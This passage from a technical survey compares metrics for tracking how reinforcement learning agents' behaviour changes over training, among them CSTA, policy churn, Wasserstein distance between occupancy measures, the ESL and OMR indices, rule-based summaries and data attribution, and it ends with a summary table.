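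These results raise doubts about CSTA's assumption that policies change little between neighbouring episodes. The 10 per cent figure may not apply to the maze and lander agents, which used a different algorithm and continuous actions. Pooling episodes is still reasonable if the changes mostly go back and forth. Suppose an agent's preferred action in some state alternates between left and right with every update. The churn in that state is as high as possible, but any two long time windows contain the same mixture of actions, so CSTA would not detect the change.

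### Differences between training runs

A similar calculation can compare finished policies from separate runs. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the inconsistency of a learning algorithm as

V = E_i,j E_s~μ [D(π_i(·|s), π_j(·|s))]

Here i and j are independent runs, D is any divergence between action distributions, and μ is the distribution of states that the algorithm's finished policies visit, so differences in states that none of these policies visit do not count. In the paper's experiments, D is a symmetric version of the KL divergence.

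Separate runs of standard training produced very different policies on 18 simulated control tasks. In three training runs where a two-legged cheetah had to learn to run, one policy began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump. A summary of any one training run would have missed the other two ways of starting.

Hussing and colleagues reduced the divergence about 100-fold by changing how strongly the algorithm rewards varied actions. Their method trains two networks to estimate future reward and encourages more variety in states where their estimates differ. With a suitable setting, average returns stayed about the same, though the agent needed somewhat more experience to learn. The strictest settings reduced returns by roughly 5 per cent for one base algorithm and more than 10 per cent for the other.

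Policies can also look alike just because they all act almost at random. To check for this, the researchers ran the policies and measured the distance between their actions at each step. These distances fell too, so the policies did behave more alike.

The same formula could describe change within one run if i and j were saved policies from different points in training. A developer could then compare an early policy with a late one in the states that either visits, without adding up all the changes in between.

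### The cost of moving a distribution

Policies that choose differently in only a few states may spend their time in very different places. To capture this, researchers compare occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The usual definition is

v_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The discount factor γ is slightly below one, so later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, for example, step 100 counts about 37 per cent as much as the first step. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights sum to one. For episodes of fixed length, one can instead give every step equal weight.

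A natural way to compare two occupancy measures is optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. If T(x,y) is the amount moved from x to y and d(x,y) is the distance between them, the 1-Wasserstein distance is

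W₁(μ,ν) = min_T Σ_x,y T(x,y) d(x,y)

The plan T must use up all of μ and produce exactly ν.

In the earlier two-region example, the share of time the agent spent in A fell from 50 to 20 per cent. Turning the early distribution into the late one means moving 0.3 of the total from A to B. W₁ is 0.3 if the regions are one unit apart and 3 if they are ten units apart. The JSD is 0.073 bits in both cases.

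The developer has to choose the distance d, which the JSD doesn't require, and the choice can change the result. Straight-line distance would treat two points on opposite sides of a maze wall as close, even if the agent has to walk a long way round. For navigation, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the length of the shortest available path. For the lunar lander, the developer would have to decide how much tilt is equivalent to one unit of height.

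Wasserstein distance also has a useful connection to reward. If the expected reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between state-action pairs, the returns of two policies can differ by at most

L × W₁ / (1 − γ)

Two policies with similar occupancy measures must then earn similar returns. This guarantee does not apply to the maze, because its reward jumps at the edges of the goal and penalty regions.

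### Following the whole path of training

Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?*, treat training as a path through the space of occupancy measures, where each update moves the policy from one point to the next. They calculate two indices from a sequence of policies π_0, ..., π_N, where v_k is the occupancy measure of π_k.

The effort of sequential learning (ESL) is the length of the whole path divided by the direct distance from start to finish:

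ESL = Σ_k W₁(v_k, v_{k+1}) / W₁(v_0, v_N)

An ESL of one means that the policy took the shortest route during training, and larger values mean that it took a less direct one. The optimal movement ratio (OMR) is the share of the path's length that brought the policy closer to the final one.

Suppose each policy keeps its agent at a single point on a line and always takes the same action. Training moves the agent's position from 0 to 4, back to 2, and then to 6. The steps total 10 and the direct distance is 6, so the ESL is 10/6, or about 1.67. The middle step, of length 2, led away from the final position, so the OMR is 8/10, or 0.8.

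Nkhumise and colleagues tested several algorithms in a 25-cell grid, where the agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite corner. The results below are averages over 40 runs with frequent rewards and predictable moves.

| Algorithm | ESL | OMR | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with fully random exploration | 6.3 | 0.61 | 672 |
| Soft actor-critic | 9.3 | 0.58 | 1,480 |
| DQN | 12.4 | 0.54 | 226 |
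| PSRL | 23.2 | 0.52 | 34 |
| UCRL2 | 47.2 | 0.49 | 61 |

PSRL chooses actions according to the probability that they are the best, and UCRL2 tries to explore all state-action pairs evenly. Both needed few updates, but each one changed the policy a great deal. Soft actor-critic needed over 40 times as many updates as PSRL but took a much shorter path, so a low ESL does not mean that an agent learns quickly.

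The ESL was generally higher when the task was harder. For soft actor-critic, it rose from 9.3 to 27.8 when rewards were rare, and to 445 when rewards were frequent but moves were partly random. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the ESL was 1,619 for soft actor-critic and 1,881 for DDPG, another algorithm for continuous actions. That comparison used only five runs, and the standard deviation for DDPG was 500, so the difference is weak evidence that soft actor-critic was more efficient.

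The very high values may also partly reflect measurement error. The researchers estimated each distance from a limited number of recorded episodes, so chance inflates it, as it does the JSD, and these errors add up over thousands of updates. If the errors made up most of the path, its length would grow with the number of updates and about half of the apparent movement would be towards the final policy. Mountain Car had about 23,000 updates, and its OMR was 0.50 for both algorithms.

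Nkhumise and colleagues interpret the OMR as a sign of exploration. It rose sharply when they counted only the last part of training, which suggests that the late movement was real. A developer could measure the sampling error directly by sampling the same fixed policy many times and calculating the length of its apparent path.

The ESL also depends on how often the developer saves the policy. Leaving out intermediate policies can only shorten the path, because the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour. The ESLs of two agents are comparable only if the developer saves their policies consistently.

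Both indices assume that the final policy is optimal. If it is not, they measure progress towards whatever policy the agent had when training stopped. This matters most on tasks that agents often fail, such as the grid with partly random moves, where DQN succeeded in only 24 per cent of runs.

The step lengths can show when behaviour changed most, but neither index shows where it changed. The transport plan does, since it specifies which visits have to move and where to. A developer could sum the plan over CSTA's regions and report, for instance, that most of the movement was from the bottom-left corner to the area near the goal.

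### Rules and simple baselines

Other researchers summarise behaviour with statistics that are easier to interpret. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, mentioned earlier for its results on loading and movement, describes agents with logical rules. The user supplies a vocabulary, such as the direction and distance of the nearest shelf, and a program uses it to search for a short set of rules that reproduces the agent's recorded choices. Under one rule, a warehouse robot moves forward when it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

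The activation rate for an action is

(times the agent took the action and the rules predicted it) / (times the agent took the action)

In a warehouse task with two robots and 32 shelves, the overall activation rate rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end, so even the final rules left most of the robots' behaviour unexplained. Because the program learned new rules at each checkpoint, the rise means that the behaviour became easier to describe in the chosen vocabulary, not that the robots increasingly followed one fixed set of rules.

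The rate does not count false predictions. A rule that predicted that the robot would move forward in every situation would score 100 per cent for that action, even if the robot usually did something else. The program's search discourages such rules, but a developer should also check how often the agent does what the rules predict.

The paper's semantic distance compares the actions that two sets of rules predict in the same situation. It is the number of actions that only one set predicts, divided by the number that at least one set predicts. If one set predicts "forward" and the other predicts "forward" and "left", the distance is 0.5. Averaging the distance over many situations gives a measure of change between checkpoints.

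The same distance can compare different agents. The two warehouse robots became more alike for most actions. In another task, two agents had to guard a target against a third. Their rules remained very different even though they shared a goal, probably because each learned to cover a different location.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used methods from the study of animals. Their agents searched for food and water in a large grid world while avoiding predators, and could see only a small area around them. The researchers tracked many simple quantities, including distance travelled, time near predators, and how often the agents made tools.

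At first, the agents mostly stayed near their starting point and waited. Around 20,000 training iterations, a little under halfway through, several measures changed abruptly. The agents began to travel further, balance food against water more carefully, and make tools much more often. The reward curve only partly showed these transitions.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also followed the entropy of the agents' action choices and the cross-entropy between those choices and simple greedy baselines. If p is the agent's distribution over actions and q is the baseline's, these are related by

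cross-entropy(p,q) = entropy(p) + KL(p,q)

During training, entropy fell while cross-entropy rose. The researchers conclude that the agents became more confident and goal-directed. Because cross-entropy is the sum of entropy and KL divergence, the KL divergence must have increased, so the agents also moved further from the greedy baseline. The fall in entropy alone could not show this, because an agent that learned to copy that baseline exactly would also become more confident.

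These statistics are useful when a developer already knows what to look for, because a graph of tool-making is much easier to read than 12 regions and ten tables of probabilities. However, they cannot show a change in something nobody thought to measure.

### Three cases in which the measures disagree

**A change in a state that the agent never visits.** Suppose a developer monitors ten states, and the agent never enters one of them. An update changes the policy only in that state, from almost certainly going left to almost certainly going right. The JSD there is close to 0.693, so the average over all ten states is about 0.069. Churn is 0.1 if all ten states count equally, but zero if the states come from the agent's own experience. CSTA and the distance between occupancy measures also give zero.

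The measures that don't detect this change are suitable for describing what happened during training. But if the agent might enter the state after deployment, perhaps because someone moves its starting point, the developer would want to know about the change, and only a test on states chosen in advance could reveal it.

Suppose the agent spends 20 per cent of its time in a state where two buttons do the same thing, and it switches from always pressing one to always pressing the other. Weighted by visits, churn is 0.2 and the average JSD between the policies is 0.139. CSTA is zero because the agent moves exactly as before. The distance between occupancy measures is 0.2 times the distance assigned between the two actions, or zero if the developer compares only states.

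Redundant actions could make churn look more important than it is, so Schaul and colleagues checked whether such actions explained their results. They gave agents all 18 Atari actions in every game, including games where many of these do the same thing. Churn hardly changed, and most switches were not between equivalent actions.

**A move to a different region.** Suppose an agent spends all its early episodes near x = 1. After one change at a junction, it spends all its later episodes near either x = 2 or x = 9, with the same spread of positions and mixture of actions. If the early and late positions do not overlap, the JSD between them is ln 2, its maximum, for either destination.

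The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the nearer destination and 8 for the further one. Zhu and colleagues point out that this difference makes it more informative when distributions do not overlap. If the change at the junction affects one of 50 equally weighted states, churn is only 0.02.

A larger distance does not always mean a more important change, though. In the maze, an agent that enters the goal just above y = 7 and one that enters the penalty region just below it finish very close together but earn opposite rewards. A Wasserstein distance based on position would be very small between their endings. CSTA placed a boundary at y = 7, so it can separate them completely.

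### From describing change to explaining it

The measures so far describe how behaviour changed but don't identify the cause, and a coincidence in time is not enough to establish it. Kalra and colleagues, for example, attribute the cart agent's drop in performance to gradients that became almost zero in episodes 666 to 672, but the policy had already become unstable at about episode 650. Because gradients determine how each update changes the network, near-zero gradients should also leave it almost unchanged, which would make successive policies more alike.

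Schaul and colleagues investigated churn experimentally by copying a partly trained agent and changing one part of its training at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the source of the training data, and when they replaced the agent's moving learning targets with observed returns. It fell dramatically only when they restricted learning to a linear function. This suggests that deep networks are a major cause of churn, since an update based on a few states can also change the network's output in many others.

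Such experiments can explain a general phenomenon, but a developer may want to know which experiences caused a particular change. Data attribution is meant to identify them by tracing a model's behaviour to items in its training data. Most methods assume a fixed dataset, but in online reinforcement learning each experience also affects the policy that collects the next ones, so its influence can spread through the rest of training.

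In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) deal with this by looking at only a short stretch of training at a time. They study PPO, a widely used algorithm that repeatedly collects a batch of experience and uses it to update the policy. For a saved version of the agent, they ask how each record in the latest batch affected either the probability of a certain action or the agent's expected return.

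The calculation compares gradients. Let g be the direction in which the network's weights would have to change to increase the target fastest, and let u be the change in weights that one record produces. For a small update,

change in target ≈ g · u

Suppose the target is the log probability of turning right at a junction, and g is (2, −1) in a network with two weights. A record that changes the weights by (0.1, 0) raises the target by about 0.2, while one that changes them by (0, 0.1) lowers it by about 0.1. Ranking the records by this score shows which experiences encouraged or discouraged the turn.

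Hu and colleagues also used the scores to remove harmful records before updating the policy. Agents then learned faster and reached higher returns on standard control, navigation and movement tasks. This is good evidence that the scores contain useful causal information, because acting on them had the expected effect.

The explanation is still local, because it can show that a record from the latest batch encouraged a right turn but not why the agent was at the junction to collect that record. The method also requires the network and the training data. A developer who has both could use CSTA to find a period when behaviour changed, then apply data attribution to versions of the agent saved during that period. For the maze and lander agents, someone would first have to adapt data attribution to soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience instead of discarding each batch.

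| Measure | What it compares | Access needed | Where behaviour changed | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSTA | Moves between regions | Log of states, labelled by episode or policy | By region | By time window |
| Policy divergence | Action probabilities before and after an update | Value estimates in preset states | Only if reported state by state | By update |
| Policy churn | Preferred actions before and after an update | Both versions of the network and a sample of states | Only if reported state by state | By update |
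| Divergence between runs | Action distributions of finished policies | Several policies and the states they visit | Only if reported state by state | Not covered |
| ESL and OMR | Occupancy measures along the training path | Recorded episodes from each saved policy | Not in the indices | From individual step lengths |
| Rule activation and semantic distance | Actions and learned rules | Log of states and actions, plus a vocabulary | By situation in the rules | By checkpoint |
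| Entropy and cross-entropy | Action choices and a simple baseline | Action probabilities and the baseline | Not covered | By checkpoint |
| Data attribution | Effects of recent records on a chosen target | Network, gradients and training records | In the state chosen as the target | By checkpoint |
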